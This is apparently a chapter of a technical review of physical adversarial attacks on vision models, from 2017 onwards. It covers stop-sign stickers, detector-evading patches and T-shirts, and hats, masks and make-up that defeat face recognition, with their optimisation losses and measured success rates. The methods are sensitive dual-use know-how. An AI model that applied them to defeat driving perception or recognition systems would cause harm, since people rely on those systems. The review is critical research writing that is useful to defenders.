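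Eykholt and colleagues ran the optimisation twice to decide where stickers should go. In the first run, the mask covered the whole sign and the penalty was the L₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. This penalty is 10 whether one pixel changes by 10 or ten pixels change by 1 each. Spreading the changes out therefore doesn't reduce it, and the optimiser concentrates them where they have the most effect. The researchers then drew a new mask, in the shape of stickers, where the changes had gathered. The second run used the L₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The single large change still gives a penalty of 10, but the ten small ones give only about 3.2, so the perturbation spreads out within the stickers.

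The researchers made two kinds of attack. For the poster version, they printed a whole sign with faint changes across its surface, to be stuck over the real one. For the sticker version, they put either graffiti-like words or black and white blocks on a real stop sign, so that people would dismiss the stickers as ordinary vandalism.

In the lab, they photographed each altered sign once at each of 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees from face-on. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car and filmed while driving straight towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame. They attacked two classifiers, one trained on US signs and one mostly on German signs. The table counts only results in which the classifier gave the sign the intended wrong label.

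| Altered sign | Classifier | Target | Lab photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, poster | US | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop, words | US | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | not reported |
| Stop, blocks | US | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stop, blocks | German | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
| Right turn, poster | US | Stop | 11 of 15 | not reported |

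The US classifier identified the unaltered stop signs correctly from every position in the lab and in every frame of the drive-by test. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) reported that paint or stickers worked "100 percent of the time". For the blocks, that figure is based on 15 photographs. An attack with a true success rate of 80 percent would still succeed on all 15 in about one of every 28 such tests.

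Where the attacks failed is more informative than how often they failed. All five failures of the word stickers occurred within 10 feet of the sign. The block stickers failed three times against the German classifier, each time at 15 feet or less. They never failed in the lab against the US classifier, but at 5 feet and 45 degrees it gave "speed limit 45" only 37 percent and "stop" 31 percent, compared with 68 and 14 percent at 40 feet. Lu and colleagues had expected attacks to weaken with distance, but these became stronger, much like the coarse prints in their own experiment.

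The drive-by tests also weaken the argument from majority voting. If the classifier reads 84.8 percent of the frames in a drive as "speed limit 45", a majority vote over all of them will give the same result. A vote over only the most recent frames could still be correct at some point, depending on where the other 15.2 percent fall, but Eykholt and colleagues report only the total. If the lab results are a guide, the correct readings would come mostly at close range, when a car should already be braking.

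The method also worked on household objects. Inception v3 labelled a microwave oven with a sticker on it as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs, and a coffee mug with a sticker on it as a cash machine in 10 of 14.

### Cropped signs and small classifiers

Eykholt and colleagues cut the sign out of each picture by hand before passing it to the classifier. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that this step had removed most of the difficulty. Both classifiers took inputs of 32 by 32 pixels. A nearby sign 300 pixels wide in the frame and a distant one 40 pixels wide both end up 32 pixels wide after cropping and resizing. A sign seen at 60 degrees appears half as wide as normal, but stretching the crop into a square largely restores its width. The classifier therefore receives similar pictures of signs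 photographed from very different distances and angles, although the distant ones contain less detail.

A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos of the altered signs. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they considered the effect too obvious to need statistics. The result is not a failed replication, because Eykholt and colleagues had optimised the stickers against two particular classifiers, with full knowledge of their weights, and nobody had yet optimised them against YOLO or Faster R-CNN.

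Eykholt and colleagues later tested the effect of cropping by repeating the block-sticker test with roughly random crops that contained at least most of the sign. The share of pictures with the target label fell to 70 percent for the US classifier and 60 percent for the German one, but 90 and 100 percent of pictures, respectively, still got a wrong label. Careful cropping had thus helped the attacker get one particular label, but the classifiers mostly misread the stop sign even without it. Researchers soon fooled detectors too. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, made a stop sign with an extreme pattern that Faster R-CNN missed, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended RP₂ to YOLO.

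The classifiers were modest research models. The US one had three convolutional layers, which scan a picture for small patterns, and one more layer that combined the results. It knew 17 types of sign and labelled 91 percent of its test pictures correctly. IEEE Spectrum reported that it was trained on only about 4,500 signs, and said it was safe to assume that real autonomous cars used something more robust. The other classifier reached 95.7 percent. Eykholt and colleagues had no German stop signs to test it on, so they replaced the German stop signs in its training data with American ones.

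As with the eyeglasses, the researchers did not test an ordinary pattern for comparison, which here would have been a sign with ordinary stickers. This matters less for the results in which the classifier output the attacker's label at all 15 positions.

### Signs that look different from different angles

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, replaced cropping by hand with a program that finds circular shapes in a video frame and passes them to a classifier. They printed altered signs 30 inches wide, put them at the roadside and drove past at about 16 kilometres per hour. The classifier labelled altered speed-limit signs as the different limit the team intended in 92.8 percent of the frames in which the program found a sign. The team also tested objects that were not road signs. The classifier gave discs with a coloured pattern in the form of a simple shape or a few words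 the label of a chosen road sign in 96.5 percent of the frames in which the program found them, and did the same for altered company logos in 52.5 percent.

The circle finder makes the test more realistic, but it looks only for edges that form a circle, so a pattern inside the circle does not have to get past a trained detector. Frames in which the program found no sign do not count, and Sitawarin and colleagues printed only designs that had done well in simulation. This selection has a large effect. When they tried the altered signs as image files on a second classifier, without optimising for it, only 7.1 percent produced the intended label. The best of the printed signs fooled the same classifier in 96.7 percent of the drive-by frames. Because that figure comes from one well-chosen sign, the 7.1 percent is closer to what an attacker could expect from a typical one.

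Sitawarin and colleagues also made signs that need no adversarial pattern. They used lenticular printing, which interleaves narrow strips of two pictures under a sheet of ridged lenses, as on a postcard that changes when tilted. A driver might see one road sign while a camera mounted at a different height captures another. The classifier correctly identifies the picture that reaches the camera, so retraining it would not help.

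They tested three such signs indoors, photographing them with a phone from 1.9 metres away at three heights. The classifier identified whichever picture was visible, with high confidence. With these lenses, a driver and a car's camera would see different pictures only if their viewing angles differed by at least 12.5 degrees. A camera half a metre above the driver's eyes would meet that condition only within about 2.3 metres of the sign. At 10 metres, it would have to be more than 2 metres above the driver's eyes. In an ordinary car, the driver and the camera would therefore usually see the same picture.

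### From a wrong label to a wrong turn

None of these experiments included a complete driving system. The cars carried cameras past signs, but the classifier's output did not affect their brakes or steering. Sitawarin and colleagues note that other sensors might contradict a misread sign, and IEEE Spectrum suggested checking signs against a map of their known locations. Tests on production cars began in 2019.

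*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether an attacker would bother computing stickers, since putting a bag over a stop sign, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it over takes far less effort and expertise. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that should have one don't, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a good argument against treating an undetected stop sign as a special danger of adversarial patterns. It is weaker for stickers that people take for graffiti, because anyone passing would notice a bag or a fallen pole, but an altered sign that people can still read may stay up for months.

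## Object detectors, from stop signs to patterned clothing, 2017 to 2026

The stickers of 2017 made two classifiers mislabel a cropped stop sign, but YOLO and Faster R-CNN still found the sign in the uncropped video. A car or surveillance camera system has to find objects in uncropped images, so a practical attack has to fool a detector. Over the next two years several groups did this, first with stop signs and then with patterns that people carried or wore.

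### Why one pattern has to defeat many boxes

Most of these groups attacked YOLOv2. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* describes a version that divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. Each box has a position, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each of 80 labels. The software multiplies the objectness score by the highest label probability and discards the box if the product is below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it heavily.

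Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that this last step makes an attack harder. If three overlapping boxes around a stop sign score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a pattern that lowers only the 0.9 to 0.05 doesn't hide the sign, because the software keeps the 0.8 box instead. Hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes can overlap one object, and the pattern has to lower all their scores. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, with one network proposing regions and a second labelling them, but it also covers each object with many overlapping regions.

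In a detector's input, the sign can be anywhere in the picture and of any size. When it moves, it falls on different grid cells, and different weights process it. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* reports that its first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the picture. An attack on a detector also has more evidence to overcome. Lu and colleagues estimated that each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, whereas the whole input to the classifiers that the 2017 stickers fooled was 32 by 32.

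A detector can also use what surrounds the object. Lu and colleagues noted that YOLO does not distinguish between pixels inside and outside a box when it decides what the box contains, but they could not say how much the outside pixels matter. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, tested this with stickers designed to hide a stop sign. Outdoors, the stickers hid a sign without a pole from YOLOv3 in 76.6 percent of video frames, but a sign on its pole in only 53 percent. For Faster R-CNN the figures were 81 and 67 percent. Zhao and colleagues also pasted the sign and pole into pictures of different scenes, and Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 93 percent of the indoor scenes and 74 percent of the outdoor ones. An attacker who controls only the face of the sign therefore leaves some of the evidence for a stop sign unchanged, although most of it still comes from the sign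 itself.

Lu and colleagues thought there were good reasons to doubt that any pattern could fool a detector across all these variations. They thought it more likely that some patterns would work occasionally, under the right circumstances, which would be much less of a nuisance.

### Three ways to hide a stop sign

The group behind the 2017 stickers replied in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* by keeping their method and replacing its loss. For a picture x that contains the altered sign, the new loss is

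$$J_d(x) = \max_{s,\,b}\; P(s, b, \text{stop sign})$$

where P is the probability that YOLOv2 assigns to "stop sign" in box b of grid cell s. The optimiser lowers the highest of these probabilities, and when another box becomes the highest, it works on that one. Once the highest is below the threshold, all the others are too. The group also placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation, and replaced the penalty on the size of the changes with one on total variation, because the old penalty had produced pixelated patterns that failed at a distance.

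Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN and wanted it to see a particular wrong object. They averaged the loss over all m regions that the first stage proposes:

$$\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(F(r_i),\,y'\big)\Big] \;+\; c\,\lVert x'-x_o\rVert_2^2$$

Here x′ is the altered sign, x_o the original, and t a random background, position, size and rotation. F(r_i) is the output for region r_i of the resulting picture, and L is large when that output does not match the target label y′. The constant c sets how strongly the optimiser is penalised for changing the sign's appearance. The first stage of Faster R-CNN discards some regions before the second labels the rest, and the discarding has no usable gradient. At each optimisation step, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage, treated the surviving regions as fixed,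 and adjusted the pattern against them.

Zhao and colleagues added a term for the inner layers of the network:

$$\min\;\; \alpha\, C \;+\; \beta\, p \;+\; \frac{c}{D}$$

C is the objectness of the box around the sign and p its probability of "stop sign". D measures how much the pattern changes the network's internal response to the sign. The software calculates D by running two pictures, identical except for the pattern, through the network and comparing the parts of each inner layer that correspond to the sign. Because D is in the denominator, the optimiser increases it. This is meant to disrupt the sign's features before later layers combine them into an output. Zhao and colleagues also put their altered sign into pictures of streets and stop signs from the web instead of onto random backgrounds. In outdoor video filmed facing the sign, the realistic backgrounds raised the success rate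 against YOLOv3 from 31 to 53 percent, and adding D raised it to 60.

The table shows how often each detector missed the printed sign or gave it another label.

| Altered sign | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical Adversarial Examples*, poster | YOLOv2 | 85.6% of frames | 72.5% of frames |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples*, two stickers | YOLOv2 | 85.0% of frames | 63.5% of frames |
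| Chen, target "person" | Faster R-CNN | 14 of 15 photos | 404 of 405 frames |
| Chen, target "sports ball" | Faster R-CNN | 14 of 15 photos | 445 of 445 frames |
| Chen, no target | Faster R-CNN | 11 of 15 photos | 367 of 367 frames |
| Zhao, stickers | YOLOv3 | 92.4% of frames | 53% of frames |
| Zhao, stickers | Faster R-CNN | 75.1% of frames | 67% of frames |

Chen and colleagues' drive-by result is the most convincing, because they put an ordinary stop sign next to the altered one. They drove towards both from about 60 metres away at up to 15 miles per hour, and Faster R-CNN found the ordinary sign in every frame. The YOLOv2 videos started only 9 metres from the sign, and the results table has no figure for an unaltered sign under the same conditions. Some of those frames also show only part of the sign as it leaves the picture, and YOLOv2 often found the stickered sign again at that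 point because the two sticker strips had already moved out of view.

Hiding the sign was easier than changing its label. In the drive-by with the "person" sign, Faster R-CNN found a person in 190 frames and nothing in 214. It labelled the "sports ball" sign a sports ball in 36 percent of frames, but Chen and colleagues admit that this pattern looks like a ball painted on the sign, so the detector was not entirely wrong. They let the optimiser change all of the red area but not the white lettering. When they made the patterns fainter, the "person" sign fooled the detector in 2 of 15 indoor photographs instead of 14. Wei and colleagues point out that strong patterns are especially conspicuous on something as uniform as a road sign.

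Lu and colleagues had also made a stop sign that Faster R-CNN missed, but Chen and colleagues object that even people had trouble seeing it against its background.

The effect of the viewing angle depended on what the attackers had simulated. Chen and colleagues left out the distortion of a sign seen from the side, and all three of their strong patterns failed at 60 degrees. Zhao and colleagues included it, and on average their stickers worked better at 60 degrees (83 percent of frames) than from straight ahead (60 percent). In a separate test, they found that YOLOv3 detected an unaltered sign about as well from the side as from straight ahead. The stickers also worked better from 20 to 25 metres away (89 percent) than from 10 to 15 metres (70 percent), but an unaltered stop sign is also harder to detect from far away, which presumably accounts for some of that difference.

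Their abstract reports a success rate of up to 92.4 percent at distances of 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. In the detailed results, that figure comes from an indoor test filmed facing the sign. The road tests are a better guide to what a car would record. With a phone behind the windscreen and the car moving at 6 or 30 kilometres per hour, the stickers hid the sign from the detector in 60 to 75 percent of frames.

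### Signs that are not there

Both *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* and *Seeing isn't Believing* also describe the reverse attack, in which a printed pattern makes the detector report a stop sign that isn't there. The attack has to create a box before it can label it, so in the YOLOv2 version the optimiser first raises a box's objectness past a set level, then raises the probability of "stop sign" for that box. With several copies of the pattern on an office wall and a cupboard, YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of frames, depending on the video. The camera was never more than 3 metres away, and the group called these results preliminary.

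Zhao and colleagues reached much greater distances by nesting one pattern inside another. The optimiser adjusts the whole poster for distant views and only its centre for close views, where the centre covers about as many pixels as the whole poster does from far away. Both patterns can therefore target the part of YOLOv3 that detects small objects, which they considered the easiest to fool because it relies on few pixels. On a cloudy day, the poster passed for a stop sign in over 98 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres, at all angles tested. From straight ahead, the rate stayed above 80 percent out to 25 metres. In sunshine it fell quickly beyond 15 metres, which they attributed to reflections. In the road tests, YOLOv3 reported the false sign in 63 to 81 percent of frames.

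Distance has opposite effects on the two attacks. Making a detector see a false sign depends entirely on the printed pattern, so the attack fails when the camera is too far away to resolve the print. Hiding a real sign gets harder as the camera approaches, because the attack has to suppress stronger evidence of the sign.

### From signs to people

Stop signs all look alike, and an attacker can calculate exactly where a sticker will appear on one. But people differ in size, clothing and pose, and a pattern on the chest leaves the face, arms and legs uncovered. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to hide people from a detector, which, as far as they knew, no one had tried before. They used a square of printed cardboard, about 40 centimetres wide, that a person holds in front of the body.

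They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the pattern onto the middle of every person it found, with random changes in size, rotation, brightness and noise. Then they ran YOLOv2 again and adjusted the pattern to reduce the highest remaining score. They tried three scores: the probability of "person", the objectness, and the product of the two. On new photographs, with the detection threshold at 0.4, YOLOv2 still found this share of the people it had found without a patch:

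| Pasted patch | People still found |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the probability of "person" | 77.6% |
| Lowers the product | 39.3% |
| Lowers the objectness | 26.5% |

Patterns designed to lower the probability of "person" barely outperformed random noise. Thys and colleagues observed that such patterns tend to make the detector label the person as something else. One came to resemble a teddy bear, one of YOLOv2's 80 labels, and the detector reported a teddy bear. Lowering the objectness score removes the box, whatever its label.

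These figures come from image files. Thys and colleagues showed video of the printed patch, which "seems to work quite well", but they did not measure its success rate. They also noticed that the person had to hold the patch in the right position, which makes sense because the optimiser had only placed it in the middle of the body.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, did measure it, but on cloth. They ran the same method on their own videos, printed the result on a T-shirt, and filmed people walking in it. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 18 percent of frames. The rate in simulation was only 24 percent, so most of the attack's weakness was present before printing. Unlike cardboard, a shirt stretches and wrinkles with every step, and rotating or scaling a flat pattern does not imitate that.

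To find out how a shirt moves, Xu and colleagues printed a chessboard on one and filmed people walking in it. Software located up to 128 corners of the squares in each frame, so they knew where those points on the cloth had moved between two frames. They then filled in the movement of all the other points with a thin plate spline, a formula for smooth bending. For a point p with coordinates φ and ψ, the shift in one direction is

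$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U\big(\lVert \hat p_i - p\rVert\big), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

The first three terms move, stretch or slant the shirt as a whole. Each term in the sum bends it according to the distance from one of the n tracked corners p̂ᵢ. The software calculates a and c so that every tracked corner lands where the camera recorded it. At each step of the optimisation, Xu and colleagues warped the pattern in one of these recorded ways before computing the loss, which was again the highest score of any "person" box. This is still expectation over transformation, with cloth movements added to the simulated views.

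They filmed 24 test videos with two or three people in view, one of them wearing the shirt. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found the person in ordinary clothes, which excluded frames where the detector simply performed badly. The table compares these results with simulations on video files.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | Detector | Simulated | Worn and filmed |
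|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | YOLOv2 | 24% | 18% |
| Xu, without cloth movements | YOLOv2 | 48% | 37% |
| Xu, with cloth movements | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| Thys and colleagues' method | Faster R-CNN | 22% | 14% |
| Xu, without cloth movements | Faster R-CNN | 34% | 26% |
| Xu, with cloth movements | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |

The cloth movements added 20 percentage points to the success rate of real shirts against YOLOv2. Even so, YOLOv2 detected the wearer in 43 percent of frames, and a camera system that raises an alarm after a few detections would have caught most wearers. The shirt worked well only within about 20 degrees of face-on and up to 4 metres away. At 30 degrees the success rate dropped sharply because part of the pattern was out of sight, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. The success rate was 32 percent when the wearer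 sat down. Crowds and cluttered backgrounds mattered much less, with success rates of 54 percent at a busy crossroads and 73 percent in an office.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from cloth printed all over with a pattern, so that some of the pattern faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns.

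Success rates are hard to compare between studies because the detection thresholds differ. Xu and colleagues counted a person as detected only if the score was at least 0.7, while Thys and colleagues used 0.4, so a person whose box scored 0.5 would count as hidden only in the first study. The stop-sign studies used lower thresholds, 0.1 in the YOLOv2 study and 0.3 in Chen and colleagues' work, which made those attacks harder.

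### What failed in print and on the body

Wu and colleagues set out to learn why patterns lose strength between the computer and the street. Their loss adds up the scores S_i of all candidate boxes instead of taking only the highest:

$$L(P) = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \max\{S_i + 1,\; 0\}^2$$

P is the pattern, and a positive score means that the detector classifies the box as containing a person. A box with a score of 1 adds 4 to the loss, a score of 0 adds 1, and a score of −1 or below adds nothing. The optimiser therefore pushes every box's score down to −1, safely below the threshold of 0, but no further.

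They measured digital attacks by average precision, which summarises how many people a detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct across all confidence thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100. YOLOv2's score fell from 63.6 to 10.7 when an optimised pattern was pasted onto every person in the photographs, and to 48 with a plain grey patch. For one version of Faster R-CNN, it fell from 82.2 to 23.5 with the optimised pattern and to 50 with the grey patch, so more than half of that drop came from simply covering part of the person.

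The physical tests used photographs of people holding posters at 15 places and wearing printed shirts at ten. The best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about 50 percent of photographs. This is close to the 57 percent that Xu and colleagues measured, although they filmed people walking. Turning the best poster upside down made it much less effective, even though its colours and shapes stayed the same, which indicates that the upright pattern exploited something specific in the detector.

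Wu and colleagues also made "paper dolls", printed photographs of people with small printed patterns laid on top. The patterns worked only slightly better on the dolls than on the posters. Paper dolls have no folds and do not move, so if cloth were the main problem, the patterns should have worked almost as well on them as in digital tests. They concluded that most of the loss occurs in the camera, through pixelation, compression and image processing. The printer could also account for some of the loss, but they judged the printouts to be very accurate.

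Wu and colleagues' findings on cloth contradict those of Xu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also used thin plate splines to warp their pattern during optimisation, but the result did worse on shirts, on posters and in simulation. They suspect that the warping made the optimisation too difficult. The choice of warps may also explain the disagreement, though neither group tested this. Xu and colleagues took their warps from recordings of a real shirt, whereas Wu and colleagues generated random ones to imitate crumpling. Random warps may include many that no shirt ever makes, and having to withstand all of them could make a pattern less effective at fooling the detector.

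### From one detector to another

All these success rates are for detectors whose weights the attacker could read. When Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on their 15 indoor photographs of the untargeted sign, six found the stop sign in all 15 and the seventh in 12. The "person" sign fooled other detectors more often, with three of the seven finding a stop sign in at most 4 photographs. Zhao and colleagues had more success with stickers optimised against Faster R-CNN, which hid the sign from four other detectors in 58 to 78 percent of outdoor frames. But their stickers optimised against YOLOv3 hid it from Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, in only 9 percent.

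The stickers and posters designed to fool YOLOv2 also had some effect on Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 40.2 percent of outdoor frames with the poster and 18.9 percent with the stickers. Some of these misses might have occurred with an ordinary sign, because the test used a high confidence threshold of 0.8.

For clothing, the results are worse for the attacker. Xu and colleagues designed T-shirt patterns against two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. In simulation, a pattern designed for one hid the wearer from the other in 10 to 13 percent of frames. Thys and colleagues' older method also reached 10 percent. Since better optimisation made almost no difference, any bold print may do about as well. Optimising against both detectors at once raised the rates to 47 percent for Faster R-CNN and 53 percent for YOLOv2, but this requires the attacker to know both. Wu and colleagues' patterns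 transferred well between detectors when tested on image files. Their YOLOv2 pattern even lowered the score of one Faster R-CNN version slightly more than the pattern made for that version. On printed shirts, this advantage largely disappeared.

A pattern can also lose its effect when only the carrier changes, such as from a poster to a shirt. Wu and colleagues found that FCOS, a newer detector design they had not optimised against, was the easiest to fool with posters but resisted the shirts. They suggest this is because a printed shirt looks more like the clothing in FCOS's training pictures than a poster does. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) also describes patterns that need not touch the object, and these depend even less on the carrier.

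The percentages above are for YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and versions of Faster R-CNN available by 2019, and they are no longer a fair estimate for a camera running a different detector in 2026. Against such a detector, the 2019 T-shirt would probably succeed closer to 10 percent of the time than 57. An attacker with access to the newer detector could rerun the optimisation, but the old figures do not predict how well that would work.

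## Hats, masks and make-up against face recognition, 2019 to 2026

The printed glasses of 2016 fooled networks that had one output for each of 10 or 143 people. Adding a person to such a network means training it again, which would be impractical on a phone. Modern systems use a network that turns any picture of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. To enrol someone, the operator stores an embedding of their face. The attacker then tries to raise or lower the similarity score between the stored embedding and the embedding of a new picture.

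### Two embeddings and a threshold

Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, divide an automatic system into five steps: it records video, detects the faces in each frame, aligns each cropped face to a template, computes its embedding, and compares this with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the embeddings a and b, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

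Suppose the threshold is 0.38 and a new photograph of an employee has a similarity of 0.70 with her stored embedding, so the system recognises her. In a dodging attack, she puts on a patterned mask that lowers the similarity to 0.10, and the system treats her as unknown. The mask has increased the angle between her new embedding and the stored one from 46 degrees to 84, past the limit of 68. To impersonate a colleague, she would have to raise the similarity with his stored embedding from perhaps 0.05 to more than 0.38.

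Dodging is easier because almost any large change to the embedding is enough. OpenFace, one network of this kind, outputs 128 numbers, and two random directions in a 128-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.09 of zero. A random change may therefore move the employee's embedding far from her stored one, but it is very unlikely to move it close to a chosen colleague's.

Raising the similarity threshold also makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) gives thresholds for ArcFace, a leading public face recognition model, ranging from 0.328 if the operator accepts a false match rate of 10 percent to 0.823 for a rate of 0.1 percent. At 0.823, the employee's ordinary photograph would fail to match even without an attack, and impersonation would be much harder. Komkov and Petiushko therefore reported similarities instead of a dodging success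 rate.

### Why a face suits an object attack

A face recognition system crops pictures automatically, whereas critics of the 2017 stop-sign stickers objected that the researchers had cropped the signs by hand. The system locates landmarks on the face, then shifts, turns and scales the picture until they match a template, which for ArcFace is 112 by 112 pixels. A pair of glasses therefore covers nearly the same pixels whether the wearer stands two metres away or six, while the patterns on T-shirts had to work anywhere in the picture.

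Cropping also removes most of what the attacker doesn't control. A face may take up less than 1 percent of the camera's picture, but it fills the recognition network's input. But alignment can't restore detail lost with distance, or the part of a pattern hidden when the head turns.

### Glasses from a generator

Sharif and colleagues used their 2019 glasses to attack systems that combined the old and new designs. They took two networks that output embeddings, OpenFace and the larger VGG, and trained a small classifier on top of each to recognise either 10 or 143 people. To test physical attacks, they included five members of the research team in the group of 10 and three in the group of 143.

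Instead of optimising one pattern directly, they trained a generator G, a network that turns a list z of 25 random numbers into a picture of eyeglass frames. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell these pictures from 16,680 images based on real designs. The generator's training combined two aims:

$$\min_G\; L_{\text{real}}(G)\;-\;\kappa\sum_z L_{\text{fool}}\big(x+G(z)\big)$$

L_real is small when the discriminator classifies the generated frames as real. L_fool is large when the face network, given the photograph x with the frames added, produces the wrong output the attacker wants. The weight κ sets the balance between the two terms. The discriminator replaces a written rule for what looks ordinary. Sharif and colleagues had tried such rules, including the smoothness penalty of 2016, but participants in a user study could tell the resulting frames from real eyeglasses.

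With full access to the networks, the new method raised the average success rate for impersonation from 31 to about 70 percent. Sharif and colleagues also tested ordinary generated frames by adding them to image files, a comparison missing in 2016. These frames dodged recognition in 3 to 22 percent of attempts, depending on the network, but impersonated a chosen person in at most about 1 percent. Before the team added pictures with glasses to the training data, ordinary frames had dodged the larger VGG classifier 27 percent of the time, so a dodging rate that high can occur without an adversarial pattern.

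### Dodging with a hat, a mask and make-up

Komkov and Petiushko printed a rectangular sticker and put it on the front of a hat. They attacked ArcFace with full access to its weights and aimed only at dodging. A sticker on a hat curves around the forehead, so they modelled it as part of a parabolic cylinder. A point at distance x from the middle of the flat sticker moves to a sideways position x′ and a depth z′ = a·x′², where a sets how strongly the sticker bends. Paper doesn't stretch, so the distance along the curve has to equal the distance on the flat sheet:

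$$|x| = \int_0^{|x'|}\sqrt{1+4a^2u^2}\;du$$

For a sticker 20 centimetres wide and a = 0.05 per centimetre, the outer edge is 8.9 centimetres to the side of the middle and 4 centimetres behind it. Seen from the front, a centimetre of pattern near that edge looks only about three quarters of a centimetre wide. The simulation then tilted the sticker to match the slope of the hat, placed it on a photograph of the wearer, and aligned the result as ArcFace would. At each step, the optimiser lowered the similarity with the wearer's stored embedding. The simulation slightly varied the bend, tilt and position between steps, as in expectation over transformation.

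Ten people aged 5 to 36 each wore a hat sticker with a pattern made for them and faced the camera in even light. In nine of the ten photographs, the similarity fell to 0.2 or less, below the lowest ArcFace threshold. For most wearers, the similarity was more than 0.5 lower than in the same hat without a sticker. The two smaller drops were for children under 10, whose similarity was already low. The test compared the stickers with a bare hat, so it does not show how much an ordinary colourful sticker would have lowered the similarity.

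Four of the ten then wore the same stickers in eight head positions and three kinds of lighting. The similarities rose, weakening the attack, but the stickers still had an effect. The effect was strongest when the wearer leaned forward and more of the sticker was visible. Komkov and Petiushko called this set of photographs too small for firm conclusions. The stickers also lowered the similarity on other face recognition models, but by less.

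Zolfi and colleagues made one pattern for all wearers and printed it on a fabric face mask. They optimised it on photographs of 100 people, using a 3D reconstruction of each face to simulate how the mask would sit. They aimed at dodging and again targeted ArcFace, with full access to the model. In the test, 15 men and 15 women each walked down a corridor past a surveillance camera seven times, wearing something different each time. The match threshold was 0.38, which gave a false match rate of 1 percent.

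| Worn in the corridor | Frames in which the system recognised the wearer |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.8% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
| Standard blue mask | 53.0% |
| Mask with a man's lower face | 30.9% |
| Mask with a woman's lower face | 28.4% |
| Adversarial pattern, fabric | 5.7% |
| Adversarial pattern, paper | 4.6% |

These percentages count only the frames in which the system found a face. To avoid false alarms, the system identified a person only after recognising them in 7 of 10 consecutive frames. It identified one of the 30 people when they wore the adversarial fabric mask, but at least 25 when they wore each of the ordinary masks. The mask with a woman's face concealed at most five people even though it prevented recognition in more than 70 percent of frames, so the frames with a correct match must have been clustered together.

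The mask's fixed position also helps the defender. When Zolfi and colleagues digitally replaced the adversarial mask in the corridor video with a plain blue one, the recognition rate rose from 5.7 to 57.3 percent.

Digital perturbations are too faint to apply as make-up. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, looked for larger changes that look like normal make-up. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), they optimised the make-up on substitute models, applied it to photographs with a virtual make-up tool, and had a make-up artist reproduce it on the wearer's face. The system under attack identified the wearers in 47.6 percent of frames without make-up, 33.7 percent with random make-up and 1.2 percent with optimised make-up. The comparison with random make-up makes this convincing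 evidence of dodging, although the system failed to identify the wearers in more than half of the frames even without make-up.

### Impersonation with eye shadow

In *Adv-Makeup*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried the harder task of impersonating someone without access to the target model. Like the 2019 glasses attack, theirs uses a generator and a discriminator, but the generator produces eye shadow, and additional loss terms blend its edges into the surrounding skin.

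A pattern optimised against several known models can still depend on details that only those models share. To reduce this, Yin and colleagues held back one of their three known models at each training step. They computed a trial update to the generator to fool the other two, tested whether the updated generator also fooled the third, and used both results for the actual update. They measured success on a fourth model that was not used in training.

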